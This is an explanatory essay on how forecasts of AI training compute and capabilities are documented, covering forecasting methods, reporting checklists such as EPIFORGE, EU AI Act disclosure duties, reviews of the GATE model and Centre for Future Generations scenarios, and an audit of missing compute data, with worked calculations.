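# Documentation and Transparency in Forecasts of AI Compute and Capabilities

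## What an AI forecast consists of and what documenting it means

AI forecasting is the attempt to estimate how much computing power developers will devote to artificial intelligence and what the resulting systems will be able to do. Officials use these estimates to set policy, investors to allocate capital, and AI companies to plan research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, observes that most of this literature appears on blogs, discussion forums and prediction platforms instead of in academic journals. Forecasts have therefore often not been through journal peer review, and a reader who wants to check one depends on its documentation, the written record of what the forecaster predicted, from which data, by what method and with how much uncertainty.

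### Inputs and capabilities

Some forecasts concern inputs: the computing power ("compute") used to train or run AI systems, the chips that supply it, the money that buys the chips, and the electricity they use. A developer fits a model to data in a training run, and researchers measure the run's compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run as of mid-2026, for the model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year.

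Other forecasts concern capabilities. Some predict a score on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks for AI systems. Some predict a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by the time it takes a skilled human, that a system can complete at a stated success rate. The broadest, known as timelines forecasts, give dates for milestones such as artificial general intelligence (AGI). Sarma and colleagues use "AGI" mainly for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level.

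Inputs such as electric power are easier to define than capabilities. A gigawatt is the same amount of power everywhere, whereas a benchmark score depends on the version of the test, the tools the model had and how much compute it could use on each answer. Predicting capabilities from compute also requires an assumption about how compute translates into capabilities.

### How forecasters work

The simplest method is trend extrapolation, which means fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produces the best-known series of this kind and explains its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human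 time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially with models' release dates, so a forecaster can calculate a doubling time and extend the trend. This works as long as whatever drove the trend continues, but it can't predict a breakthrough or a stall.

Compute-based models add a mechanism. The forecaster estimates how much compute a capability would require using the methods of some base year, then looks for the first year t in which a developer could afford it:

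S(t) × H(t) × A(t) ≥ R

Here S is the money spent on the largest training run, H is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, A is the gain from algorithmic progress since the base year (better methods reach the same performance with less compute) and R is the requirement. The product of S, H and A is called effective compute. If the forecaster puts probability distributions on R and on the growth rates, the model gives a probability for each year. Past trends are some guide to S, H and A, but R is much harder to estimate. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model based its estimates of R on analogies with brains and evolution. Their central values range from about 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's summary.

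Expert surveys ask people who work in the field for their forecasts. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues recruited researchers who had published at six venues and asked them for probabilities or years. They gave random subsets different wordings of the same question to test the effect of wording, which was large. Sarma and colleagues report that the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, though many readers would consider these targets similar. Surveying a panel repeatedly also shows how views change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* presents the eighth wave of a panel survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with top records in forecasting tournaments.

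In a tournament, participants give probabilities on questions for which the organisers have already fixed the resolution criteria, the rules for deciding the answer. Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule (a formula that rewards probabilities close to what happened) turns each forecast into points. Platforms such as Metaculus do this continuously and pool their users' forecasts; prediction markets use bets. Making a question decidable also makes it narrower. In early 2026, Metaculus users put AGI at about 2033, and Sarma and colleagues suspect that such platforms give earlier dates than surveys with broader definitions because they need concrete tests.

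Scenario writers follow one course of events in detail. AI 2027, for example, traces a path from existing systems to automated AI research. Almost no scenario will come true in every detail. Sarma and colleagues compare using scenarios to defence planning, where officials prepare for a plausible and serious contingency without first agreeing on how likely it is. The methods also draw on each other's results. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel to predict METR's time horizons, and scenario writers borrow growth rates from trend data.

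### The layers of a full record

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, proposes a demanding minimum for anyone who publishes a forecast date. The forecaster should define the target in operational terms and report the benchmark, its version, and the exact model, tools and compute budget behind each score. Costa also asks for the observations that connect the predictor to the outcome, the sources and how far they depend on each other, and a backtest (a run of the method on past data) with its rules fixed in advance. A full record should also include funding and outside review, which Costa's list omits, because they bear on how hard anyone has challenged the result.

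Many problems with forecasts start with an unclear target. "AGI by 2030" may mean a first working system inside a company, its wide use, or measurable effects on the economy. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects the first in 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on work until 2045 can both be right. Resolution criteria can also mislead. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's introduction to its panel found an error in the framing of one question, which required forecasters to predict other people's later judgement rather than a measured event. The institute revised its report, but nobody outside could have found the error without the question's wording.

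For data, the record has to show where each number came from, including estimates. Developers often do not disclose training compute, and *Estimation*, a page of Epoch AI's database documentation, describes how the group estimates it. Epoch AI works from chip type and running time, from the model's architecture and the quantity of training data, or, if it can use neither method, from benchmark scores. It labels the estimates based on benchmark scores so that researchers studying how compute affects those scores can exclude them, since using them would make the analysis circular.

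Assumptions cover what cannot be determined from the data, such as whether a growth rate will last. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that if the leading companies come to hold a much larger share of the world's AI compute, their growth will depend on how fast the industry can produce more. A forecaster who extends the present trend to 2030 assumes that growth will last, whether or not the forecast states this. Equations or code let a reader change an assumption and recalculate the forecast, which is called a sensitivity analysis. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data.

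Forecasters need to explain what an interval covers. When Epoch AI projected how many AI models would exceed 10^26 FLOP, it published a median case with conservative and aggressive alternatives, and gave each an 80% interval. The intervals reflect uncertainty about hardware prices, the length of training runs and the spread of compute across models. Other uncertainties appear only as differences between the three cases, so readers need the documentation to see that no single interval covers all the uncertainty. Sometimes the interval matters more than the estimate. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that METR's 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 came with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

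Sarma and colleagues are unusually open about their interests and how their review was produced. They disclose philanthropic funding, say that language models wrote most of the prose, and name the people who gave feedback, including Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo, whose own forecasts the review discusses. Without the names, readers could not judge whether this involvement is reassuring or a little too close.

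Dated versions matter because measurements are revised. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks, the estimated doubling time for time horizons since 2023 fell from about 165 days to 131, while the figure for the whole period since 2019 stayed near 196. Ten doublings take 4.5 years at the older post-2023 rate and 3.6 at the newer one, so a forecast that cites "METR's doubling time" is ambiguous unless it gives the version and starting year. METR also logged the correction of a statistical mistake in March 2026. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's current estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, down from the 14.5 first reported. Epoch AI's *Changelog* lists similar revisions, including a redefinition of the group's confidence grades as 90% intervals.

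### A small example

Suppose a forecaster announces that the largest training run will reach 10^28 FLOP in a little over three years. The calculation behind it might be very short. Start from a largest run of 10^26 FLOP, assume growth by a factor g each year, and the wait is

t = ln(10^28 / 10^26) / ln g

With g = 4, this gives 3.3 years. Threefold growth gives 4.2 years, and fivefold growth gives 2.9. If the largest runs grew only as fast as chip sales (g = 2.5), the result would be 5.0 years.

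Readers can dispute the growth rate, but if it is stated they can compare it with published trends. The starting value is harder to check. If the developer disclosed nothing, someone had to estimate it by multiplying a guessed number of chips by a guessed running time, the chips' peak speed, and the share of that speed achieved in practice, which Epoch AI puts at 30–50% for large runs. They also had to decide whether to include fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, which Epoch AI records separately. Epoch AI grades its estimates by how much of this is guesswork. A "confident" value should lie within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within 10 and a "speculative" one within 31, each with 90% probability. Its figure for GPT-4, which rests on secondhand reporting, is speculative. The table gives the wait in years if the true starting value differs from the stated 10^26.

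| True starting value | Threefold growth | Fourfold growth | Fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 times lower | 7.3 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| 3 times lower | 5.2 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 10^26 FLOP, as stated | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 3 times higher | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| 31 times higher | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

At fourfold growth, a 31-fold error moves the date by two and a half years in either direction, about twice the gap between the dates that threefold and fivefold growth give. A reader who has the date, the target and the growth rate can work backwards to the number 10^26, but can't work out how the forecaster arrived at it, and so whether it deserves the narrow band or the wide one. Without that explanation, readers can't check the result, even though they have every figure in the formula.

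### Right, believed and repeatable

Reliability is how closely forecasts match what happens. It includes calibration, which means, for example, that events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. Credibility is how far readers believe a forecast, whether or not it proves right. Reproducibility is whether another person can get the same numbers from the record. Documentation directly affects reproducibility, but any effect on reliability or credibility needs separate evidence. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) presents a tool that makes AI forecasting agents set out their reasoning in a structured report, and likewise cautions users not to treat such a report as a guarantee of reliability.

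Readers can find an estimate credible even when they cannot reproduce it. In November 2026 METR published an estimate, based on internal data from the AI company Anthropic, that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and took out most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. The blogger TheZvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report moved many readers towards shorter timelines, though none of them could redo the central analysis.

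The same episode suggests how an opaque forecast can be right: the forecaster may have good information and keep it private. According to TheZvi, people inside the AI companies had long been warning of short timelines based on information they did not share, while METR's own team did not expect substantial acceleration. If METR's estimate holds up, the company insiders made the better forecast, even though they showed less evidence for it.

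A documented forecast can still be wrong. Epoch AI later found that OpenAI's published analysis of training compute, *AI and Compute*, had put the growth rate too high, and saw signs that the trend was already breaking when the analysis came out. Publication made the error easier to find. A forecast can also be accurate about its stated target but misleading about what readers care about. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that this is true of time horizons, because data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than extrapolations from METR's self-contained tests imply. METR warns in its documentation that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, but some people have used its results without accounting for this.

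Comparing forecasts with outcomes would settle many such disputes, but the broadest milestones have not been reached yet. As Sarma and colleagues note, nobody can measure a forecaster's error on the date of AGI before AGI arrives. Each year without AGI counts against people who were sure it would come early but does little to test forecasts of 2047 or 2116. Even AGI's arrival would provide only one outcome, which cannot show whether someone's 50% forecasts come true half the time.

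Forecasters can instead score forecasts on questions that resolve sooner, such as whether a system will exceed a given benchmark score by a given date. These forecasts build a track record, but success on them may not carry over to the larger question. Sarma and colleagues cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts debated the dangers of AI for months and still disagreed substantially.

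## What forecasters are asked to disclose and what they do disclose

Most standards for documenting an AI forecast are voluntary. Researchers have written general advice on forecasting, a proposed minimum standard for AI forecasts and a formal checklist for epidemic forecasts. The European Union imposes narrower duties on companies that develop the largest models. Forecasters only partly meet these standards.

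### Advice, a minimum and a checklist

Luke Muehlhauser wrote *Reasoning Transparency* (2017) for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has also published AI forecasts. He starts from the reader's need to know how far a document should change their mind. He makes three main recommendations: open with a summary linked to the supporting sections, show which considerations matter most to the conclusion, and state how confident the author is in each major claim and what supports it. He also recommends providing, where possible, quotations with page numbers, data and code, archived copies of sources, and notes of conversations with experts.

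This scheme separates confidence from support. An author can express confidence with a word such as "plausible" or, if the claim matters enough, a probability. Muehlhauser, for example, gave a 70% interval of 10 to 120 years for the arrival of high-level machine intelligence and called the interval unstable. Support can be anything from a careful reading of several studies to a vague impression, provided the author says which it is. Muehlhauser once gave cost estimates and added that they came from vague memories of conversations and might be wrong by a factor of ten. For a table of probabilities that various animals are conscious, he explained that he had produced the numbers by intuition and filled in the contributing factors afterwards. A forecaster who disclosed this about an AGI date would keep readers from assuming that the date was calculated from the listed reasons.

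All this takes time, and Muehlhauser thinks most analysts shouldn't go as far as his example of full treatment, a 125-endnote review of a malaria charity by the charity evaluator GiveWell. He bases his advice on his own experience and doesn't claim that transparent analyses are more accurate.

The minimum proposed by Costa, outlined earlier, is more specific to AI. It has six items:

1. the target, including the population it covers;
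2. the benchmark, with the history of its test items and the function that links scores on one version to scores on another;
3. the model and its setup, including the judge that scores its answers;
4. the observations that connect predictor and outcome, with a model of why other values are missing;
5. the sources and their dependence on each other, with any independent replications;
6. a backtest, judged by proper scoring rules or by how often outcomes fall inside the stated intervals.

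The fourth item reflects Costa's audit, in which few systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon. Costa wants forecasters to show where the data end and extrapolation begins, without waiting for perfect data.

Epidemiologists developed a longer list through a more formal process. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* (Pollett, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) presents the 19-item EPIFORGE checklist. A steering committee drafted 20 items, and a panel of 46 modellers and users of models then rated each from 1 to 10 over three rounds of email. Items with a mean rating of 8 or more were kept, those below 5 were dropped, and the panel discussed the rest at a meeting in January 2020.

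Several EPIFORGE items would improve Costa's list. Under these items, authors provide their data and code or explain why they can't, and they justify how far ahead they forecast. They also say whether they made the forecast before the outcome was known, and put a dated version number on published results so that others can confirm this. Finally, they compare the model with a simple alternative, such as a seasonal average, where one exists. Costa's six items include no such comparison. This seems to be a gap, because without one readers can't tell whether an elaborate model of AI progress does better than a straight line through last year's data. Costa does ask for more detail than EPIFORGE on how researchers measured each score.

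Like Costa's list, EPIFORGE leaves out funding and outside review. Muehlhauser says readers want to know about conflicts of interest, but none of his seven recommendations deals with them. The evidence behind the checklists is also limited. Pollett and colleagues note that the reporting of medical studies improved after journals made similar checklists compulsory, and stress that EPIFORGE is a reporting standard, not advice on how to forecast. Other researchers have turned it into a grading tool. *A systematic review of the data, methods and environmental covariates*, which covers maps of mosquito-borne disease risk, scores each study out of 18 on nine criteria derived from EPIFORGE.

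### Duties under European law

The EU's AI Act is binding law and singles out general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting this threshold or of expecting that it will, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports. The Commission reasons that companies allocate compute well before a large training run and so can tell in advance whether a model will meet the threshold. The notification must include the estimated compute and how it was calculated, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of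 practice*.

This makes the notification a small forecast, and the method can decide the answer. Suppose a company plans to run 10,000 chips for 30 days, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. If the chips achieve 40% of that speed, the run will use

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

and the company has to notify. At 30% the total is 0.78 × 10^25, below the threshold, and at 50% it is 1.3 × 10^25. All three figures lie in the normal range for large runs. The company also has to know which training to count. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, explains that the Commission dates a model's lifecycle from the first large pre-training run and treats it as the same model through later development.

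These details come from the European Commission's (2025) guidelines, which have an annex on training compute. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

A separate document, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, covers forecasts of capability. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code commits signatories to a written safety framework. For each systemic risk, they normally define tiers by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Measure 1.1 commits signatories to estimate when they "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may draw on surveys or on forecasts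 made jointly with other developers. They must justify the estimate, "including underlying assumptions and uncertainties".

In principle this is a good forecasting question, because the developer defines the target in advance and has better information than outsiders. Signatories also have to reassess the framework at least every 12 months after releasing a model, and sooner if they have reason to think it is no longer adequate. Each update includes a version number, a date and an explanation of the changes. But Measure 1.1 leaves out Costa's sixth item, so developers have to explain their estimates but don't have to report how earlier ones turned out. The measure also doesn't specify how much detail a justification needs, so one company could submit a forecasting model with code and another a paragraph.

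The first reader is the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these rules. Under Measure 1.4, it receives the unredacted framework within five business days of confirmation. Confidentiality rules protect what companies submit, and the Code also states that everyone will treat information about future developments as subject to change. That is reasonable for business plans, but it also makes a poor forecast easier to excuse.

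The Code is voluntary. The Commission and the EU's AI Board have accepted it as an adequate way to show compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, but developers may choose another way. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for the underlying rules. Those rules include the compute notification, so a developer can't avoid it by declining to sign the Code. Only signatories commit to providing timeline estimates. METR's template for signatories, *Safety Security Framework* (2025), has a section for estimated timelines to higher tiers.

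How companies should produce these estimates was still under discussion in 2026. In March, a taskforce of signatories considered combining companies' forecasts into a single industry view, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Pooling could protect commercial secrets and cancel out some errors. But it could also hide the estimate of a company that expects to reach a dangerous tier much earlier than its rivals, which is probably the estimate a regulator most needs. In July, the taskforce moved on to other topics, including monitoring models after release, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

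It is also unclear who will examine the estimates. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter warned in an accompanying statement that the AI Office seemed to have nobody assigned to follow developments at the frontier. They recommended a foresight unit staffed by people with a strong technical record.

### What forecasters have released

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asks how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to 100%. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models how AI automation would affect the whole economy. Epoch AI's "AI in 2030" extends trends in compute, power and data to the end of the decade. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published a set of scenarios called *Advanced AI Possible Futures* in 2025.

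The table compares these four with the timeline estimates that developers must provide under the EU Code. The last column shows what the Code requires, because developers send the estimates themselves to the AI Office. The entries for "AI in 2030" come from Epoch AI's annual impact report (2026), and a dash there means the report does not cover the item.

| | Davidson | GATE | AI in 2030 | Centre for Future Generations | Developers under the EU Code |
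|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and inputs | Parameter values and the reasons for them | Plausible ranges and reasons, in an appendix | Past trends in compute, power and data | Definitions of 25 parameters; compute growth rates | Assumptions behind each estimate |
| Code or equations | Mathematical description; Epoch AI staff wrote the code | Equations; solution method in an appendix | — | Written rules for selecting scenarios | Not specified |
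| Adjustable online model | Yes | Yes | — | Fixed projections | Not specified |
| Sensitivity and uncertainty | Random sampling of inputs; sensitivity analysis | Users can vary inputs and switch on extra constraints | — | Several scenarios without probabilities | Uncertainties; range or distribution optional |
| Funding and interests | Published by a grant-maker | Epoch AI lists funders, clients and conflicts | Google DeepMind commissioned it | Excluded experts with direct industry ties | Developer forecasts its own models |
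| Outside review | 27 people named for feedback | Review published in full | — | 18 people named | Not specified |

Davidson's report documents its forecast well, with separate tables for the model's results and his own beliefs. Across many runs with randomly sampled values for the uncertain inputs, the middle 80% of the model's results range from 0.8 to 12.5 years, with a median of about 3. Davidson's own range is 0.3 to 20 years around the same median. He explains that he adjusted the results by eye, mainly because the model leaves out some kinds of sudden progress and some delays in training and deploying AI. Readers can rerun the model, and although they can't reproduce the adjustment, they know that he made it and in which direction. Muehlhauser recommends this kind of disclosure when an author can't set out all the reasoning. Readers can also catch small errors, such as the summary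 elsewhere that gives the model's upper figure as about 11 years instead of 12.5.

A comparison of documents can establish what a forecaster disclosed and how much of the work another person could repeat, but not whether Davidson will be right. Finding out whether disclosure improved the forecast would require outcomes and some idea of what the same forecaster would have predicted without having to show the work. GATE does well on most rows of the table, yet with its default settings it predicts economic growth of 23% a year in 2027. In *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), Potlogea and Ho of Epoch AI explain that they consider this extremely unlikely. They built the model for qualitative insight, and seven months later Epoch AI still listed calibration with real-world data as further work.

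Funding is harder to interpret. "AI in 2030" examined possible obstacles to continued growth in training compute and found that developers, including Google DeepMind, which paid for the report, could probably overcome each one. This doesn't make the conclusion wrong, and Epoch AI had its own reasons to reach it, but readers who know about the funding may want to examine the treatment of obstacles more closely. Epoch AI reports 13 commissioned projects and consultations in 2025 and publishes a list of its funders, clients and conflicts of interest. Its impact report quotes a policy researcher who calls the group trusted "by all camps" in Washington. This is some evidence of credibility, though Epoch AI chose the quotation for a document it uses to seek donations.

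The lists of names also show how small this field is. Epoch AI staff programmed Davidson's model, and Davidson now sits on Epoch AI's board. He also advised the Centre for Future Generations, as did Anson Ho of Epoch AI and two members of the group behind AI 2027, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Muehlhauser had all given Davidson feedback. The Centre took its historical compute figures from Epoch AI and its upper limits from Epoch AI and AI 2027. It makes sense to consult these people because they know the subject. But if three forecasts agree after the same few people have commented on all of them and supplied much of the data, the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Costa asks forecasters to disclose this kind of dependence (item 5).

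### An outside review of GATE

Epoch AI published a full review of GATE, so readers can see what the reviewer thought, which they couldn't learn from a name alone. The reviewer filled out a journal-style form with questions on strengths, weaknesses and whether to publish. The reviewer recommended publication and could imagine the paper in a leading economics journal, but had substantial criticisms.

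GATE has three linked parts. Investment buys chips and research, which add to effective compute; effective compute allows AI to automate more tasks; and automation raises output, some of which goes back into AI. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest so as to maximise the value of consumption over time. The result depends heavily on how far the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back the rest. GATE represents this with a number, ρ, in a standard formula for combining tasks. In simplified form,

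L = (average of x^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

where x is the work done on each task, by people or AI, and L is labour's combined contribution. With ρ below zero, abundant work on one task can't fully replace scarce work on another. Suppose AI does unlimited work on half the tasks while human work on the other half stays the same. At GATE's default of ρ = −0.65, L can rise to at most 2.9 times its original value. At ρ = −2 the limit is 1.4.

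The reviewer's main objection was that GATE keeps ρ fixed. An AI system that does routine tasks makes an experienced professional more valuable, but a more capable system might supervise or replace that professional, so the relationship between human and AI work should change over the period the model covers. The reviewer thought that many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold if ρ changed over time or differed widely across the economy. The reviewer would have been much more confident in GATE's predictions if it had addressed this, but advised leaving it for a later model.

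The reviewer also objected to the paper's idea that AI turns labour into something the economy can accumulate, like machinery. In the reviewer's view, algorithms and chips accumulate, but a running copy of an AI model is like a temporary worker, because its user can switch it on and off. The reviewer described this as the one real disagreement with the paper and the other points as next steps.

The reviewer also questioned how GATE handles the tradeoff between training compute and the compute needed to run models. The draft suggested that a larger model might need proportionally less extra compute for a complex task. But larger models generally have the highest price per token (a word or part of a word). Perhaps they need fewer tokens, or companies are recovering their training costs through the price. The reviewer wanted the paper to specify which, preferably with numbers. The reviewer also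 asked for a test of what would happen if apparently exponential trends, such as software efficiency doubling about every 16 months, eventually flattened.

The reviewer wanted to see how taxes and subsidies would alter the planner's path. These could have large effects on timelines and, in the reviewer's view, would be easy to add. The usual assumption that companies invest too little in research might not hold for AI, because some of the harm they risk causing would fall on others. The reviewer also complained that the draft was long and repetitive, and that its main text didn't explain how the authors solved the model.

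The March 2025 GATE paper has an optional setting that puts a gap between the social and private returns to research, which partly meets the reviewer's request about taxes and subsidies. The paper also acknowledges that new tasks may appear as AI automates old ones, another of the reviewer's concerns. But the model still has a planner and accumulating "digital workers", and in June Potlogea and Ho were still using a fixed ρ and describing AI labour as something that accumulates. Without a comparison of drafts, nobody can tell whether the optional setting came before or after the review, so it is hard to credit the reviewer even with that.

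Potlogea and Ho say that GATE's early results looked too aggressive, so the team added three optional constraints: the gap in research returns, uncertainty among investors, and difficulty for displaced workers in moving to other tasks. With all three switched on, GATE still gives growth of 12% a year when AI can automate 40% of tasks, and above 30% around full automation. The default model implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. The first two constraints together cut initial investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far more than was actually being spent. Potlogea and Ho warn that a modeller who keeps adding constraints until the output looks sensible may be building in the desired answer. They left the constraints off by default and explained why. This seems the right choice for a tool that lets users explore assumptions, but it means visitors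 see the least plausible figures first.

### Scenarios revised before publication

By contrast, the Centre for Future Generations published no reviews of its scenario but described some of the changes they led to. Experts saw a first draft in September 2024 and joined feedback sessions that November, and some sent further comments up to April 2025. The team had assumed that an AI arms race between the United States and China would end in open conflict. Some experts thought a long, tense rivalry was more likely, so the scenario now has two endings. Readers can trace that revision to the review, which they can't do for any revision to GATE. But they have to rely on the Centre's account of what the experts said, and they can't see which criticisms it rejected.

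The Centre also explains how it chose its scenarios. It began with 25 factors, kept nine and treated each as either happening or not, which gives 512 combinations. The team removed those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. It also removed some plausible cases. For instance, it dropped futures in which powerful models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because policymakers have more to learn from scenarios that include misuse. The Centre assigns no probabilities, and this selection is one reason readers shouldn't infer how likely an outcome is from the number of scenarios that include it. EPIFORGE makes a similar distinction between forecasts of what will happen and projections of what would happen under stated conditions.

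The Centre discloses enough for readers to find some inconsistencies. It defines a "narrow" American lead over China as less than one year, but defines the same term as at least one year when explaining which combinations it removed. The removal makes sense only with the first definition. Its compute projections start with annual growth factors of between 2.5 and 3.5, depending on the scenario, and reduce growth each year by a further factor of 0.7 to 0.9. If this reduction is applied literally to the slowest scenario, the growth factors are 2.5, 1.75, 1.2 and 0.86, so the largest training runs would be shrinking by the fourth year. Readers have to consult the Centre's table of yearly rates to find out how it applied the reduction. The Centre also refers to a group of 20 experts, but its list names 18, three of whom are its own senior fellows.

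### Predictions registered in advance

OpenAI provided an early example of a developer testing its own forecast. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company registered a prediction of GPT-4's success rate on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, before it finished training the model. The prediction extrapolated from smaller models, some of which had used a thousandth of the compute, and came close to the actual result. OpenAI planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before starting future large training runs, and hoped other developers would do the same. It is unclear whether more such predictions followed.

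This forecast covered one model on one test, and the training run was already under way, so it is very different from predicting a date for AGI. OpenAI also published the prediction together with the result, so outsiders had to trust that the company had made it beforehand and hadn't chosen it from several. EPIFORGE's dated version numbers would have fixed this weakness. Developers who sign the EU Code will leave a better record in one respect, because the AI Office will hold dated versions of their estimates and could compare them with later models.

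## Audits of the data behind AI forecasts

Forecasters who disclose every step may still be working from incomplete or unstable data. Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from trends in training compute, found that the public data couldn't support the analysis, and published an audit of the data instead. The audit is a preprint by a single author, who chose the sample and coded the entries. Costa released the tables and scripts, so others can check the counts.

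### Where compute data are missing

Costa's evidence runs to 12 August 2026 and covers 62 systems. Of these, 27 are closed, meaning that the developer keeps the trained model private, and 35 are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. This isn't a census. Costa picked the systems that the planned analysis needed, added others of historical or current importance, and lists four releases that the sample misses. For each system, Costa looked for an estimate of training compute, mainly in Epoch AI's data, and for a METR time horizon. The totals imply this breakdown:

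| | Compute only | Time horizon only | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 1 | 19 | 7 | 27 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

A forecaster who wants to relate compute to time horizons therefore has seven data points. Nineteen closed systems in the sample have no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026, so the data are thinnest for the models that matter most to a forecast.

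The zeros for open-weight systems may overstate the problem a little. METR's update log lists several open-weight models it tested in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Costa used version 1.1 of the measure, for which METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models. Also using the older version might recover a few more data points, but would mix two scales.

Costa points out that whether compute figures are disclosed depends on the developer, the date and whether the model is open. A trend line through the disclosed systems can therefore be biased, whereas random withholding would only make it less precise. Suppose a forecaster knows about two older models, one that used 10^24 FLOP and has a 5-minute horizon, and one that used 10^25 FLOP and has a 20-minute horizon. Tenfold compute appears to multiply the horizon by four, so the forecaster predicts 80 minutes for a run of 10^26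 FLOP. Two newer models with better training methods have reached 80 minutes with 10^25 FLOP and 320 minutes with 10^26, but their developers haven't disclosed the compute. A line through all four points would show an eightfold gain for each tenfold increase in compute and would predict 320 minutes at 10^26. The forecaster's prediction is too low by a factor of four, and the error can't be detected from the disclosed data.

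The bias can also go the other way. If developers did not disclose large runs that turned out badly, compute would look more productive than it is. Even the full line in this example doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because it also reflects better methods. Costa likewise treats the line through the seven real systems, which cluster in time, as only a description. A forecaster can check how much the missing compute values matter by giving those systems a range of plausible values and refitting the line.

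### Estimating undisclosed compute

Epoch AI's documentation shows where such values can come from. Outsiders who know the hardware can do the same calculation as a company checking a planned run against the EU threshold. Take 20,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second that run for 90 days (7.8 million seconds) and achieve 40% of that speed, known as 40% utilisation:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

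The total is 4.7 × 10^25 at 30% utilisation and 7.8 × 10^25 at 50%, so not knowing the utilisation makes the estimate uncertain by about 25% in either direction. Epoch AI still grades the estimate "confident" if utilisation is the only unknown.

Guesses about the chips and the running time add more uncertainty. If the developer might have used anything from 10,000 to 40,000 chips for 60 to 120 days, the total could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10^25 to 2.1 × 10^26. The number format also matters, because a chip works faster when it uses fewer bits for each number. Epoch AI gives the example of MedBERT, a model whose developers reported one week of training on one chip but not the format or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits. Those missing details alone could change the estimate by a factor of four, enough to lower its grade to "likely".

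Where a developer discloses the model's design and the amount of training data, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations, since this usually avoids guessing the utilisation. For a standard language model that goes through its data once, the rule of thumb is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the adjustments takes about four more. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens would need 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about the same as the hardware example. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only part of the network for each token, and then only the active parameters count. An outsider who knows the total size of such a model but not the active share can be far off.

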